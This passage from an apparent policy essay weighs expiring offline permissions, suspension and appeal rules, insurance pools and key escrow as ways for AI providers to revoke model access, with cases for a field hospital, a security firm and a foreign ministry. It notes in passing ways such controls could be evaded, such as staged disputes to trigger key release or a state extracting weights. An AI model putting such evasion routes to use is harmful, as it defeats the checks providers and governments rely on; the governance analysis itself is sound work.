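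A compromise is to let one party suspend renewals for five days and require a second to confirm the suspension within that time. If machines have 7-day permissions that they renew daily, an unconfirmed suspension ends before any of them stops. The first party could abuse this by ordering one five-day suspension after another, so the rules would have to limit repeats. They should also specify who can restore access. O'Brien and colleagues note that after AstraZeneca paused a Covid-19 vaccine trial, it needed approval from regulators in five countries to resume it.

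An offline permission also works as a notice period, since a customer with at least six days left has six days to prepare, though a wrongdoer gets the same warning. For hosted customers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest notifying safety-critical users first, then other businesses, then individuals.

Appeals raise a similar problem. If renewals continue during an appeal, anyone with something to hide will appeal to gain time, but if they stop, a government can win a weak case by delaying it. The provider could keep renewing ordinary capabilities and suspend only the dangerous ones until the appeal ends. The customer also needs to know why access was revoked, and even Anthropic did not receive detailed reasons when the June order arrived.

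Contracts can settle some of this beforehand. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advises lawyers to reconsider clauses on suspension, export controls and events beyond a party's control. O'Brien and colleagues want exceptions to service guarantees, so that a provider is not under pressure to restore a dangerous model. They also suggest that AI companies pool their losses from withdrawing models, as shipowners do through mutual insurance. If the pool also paid customers, a hospital could get compensation for a mistaken cut-off, but it would still have to treat patients without the model in the meantime.

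### Escrow

In an escrow arrangement, an independent agent holds something and releases it under agreed conditions. A software customer may use one to get a program's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. Similarly, an AI customer could keep an encrypted model on its premises while an agent holds the key, which the agent would release if the provider closes or a tribunal finds that a revocation was wrongful.

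Releasing readable weights would permanently end the provider's control. It is safer for the agent to send an expiring key, and only to protected hardware that passes attestation. The agent then takes over the provider's role for a limited time and can stop renewing the key if the customer misuses the model.

The agent is an obvious target for thieves and could itself sell the key. A customer might stage a dispute to trigger the release, and a government could order the agent to release the key or withhold it. Choosing an agent in another country protects the customer from the provider's government, but that government may forbid the provider from sending the key abroad.

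### A hospital, a security firm and a foreign ministry

The terms below are starting points, based on the four inputs.

| User | Offline permission | Main protection against a mistaken cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Field hospital | 30 days for translation and drug checks; 24 hours for detailed work on pathogens | Emergency codes and a weaker local model |
| Security firm | 8 hours for finding exploitable flaws | An older model and a fast appeal |
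| Foreign ministry | 30 days for ordinary work | An open-weight model on its own computers |

The hospital can have a long permission for translation and drug checks because a thief would gain little from them. Many of the revocations that reach it will concern somebody else's misuse, so m is probably large compared with j. A 30-day permission would have outlasted the June suspension. The hospital's permission for pathogen work should stay short, with emergency codes for an outbreak, because even a trustworthy customer can be robbed. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company decides not to exempt approved customers from a shutdown because attackers could break into their accounts.

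The security firm has the strongest case for a short term. ENISA describes an organisation that recorded about 80 software vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began using frontier AI tools, it recorded about 500 a day. An honest firm would therefore lose a great deal from each day without access, but a thief could use the same tools to find flaws just as fast.

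The firm usually has a good connection, so it can easily renew an 8-hour permission every morning. If its staff are testing a client's isolated network, they can carry a signed renewal into the building. Eight hours is still long enough for a serious attack, so the provider also has to vet the firm and require a passphrase on each machine. A mistaken revocation would stop the firm's work the same day. Lengthening the permission to avoid this would be dangerous, but a fast appeal could restore access for firms the provider has already vetted. In June, some organisations already approved for Mythos 5 regained access before the government lifted the controls.

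In the foreign ministry's case, the two governments disagree about which revocations are mistakes. If the United States cuts the ministry off during a trade dispute, it will consider the revocation justified and the ministry will consider it an abuse. They would put different numbers into the same formula, so no term can satisfy both. A permission long enough to protect the ministry from political pressure would also let it ignore sanctions. The ministry might even use its state resources to extract the weights.

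Thirty days would give the ministry some time to move to another system, but probably not enough, since the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to replace Claude. A European ministry would also have few domestic alternatives. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, no frontier AI laboratory is headquartered in the EU, and European companies' share of the region's cloud market has fallen from about 29% in 2017 to about 15%.

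The ministry can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers. That model may be up to a year behind the best models, so the ministry could still use a better one under a 30-day permission for work that can wait. It should keep its essential work on the open-weight model from the start, because a diplomatic crisis would leave little time to find out whether the weaker model was good enough.
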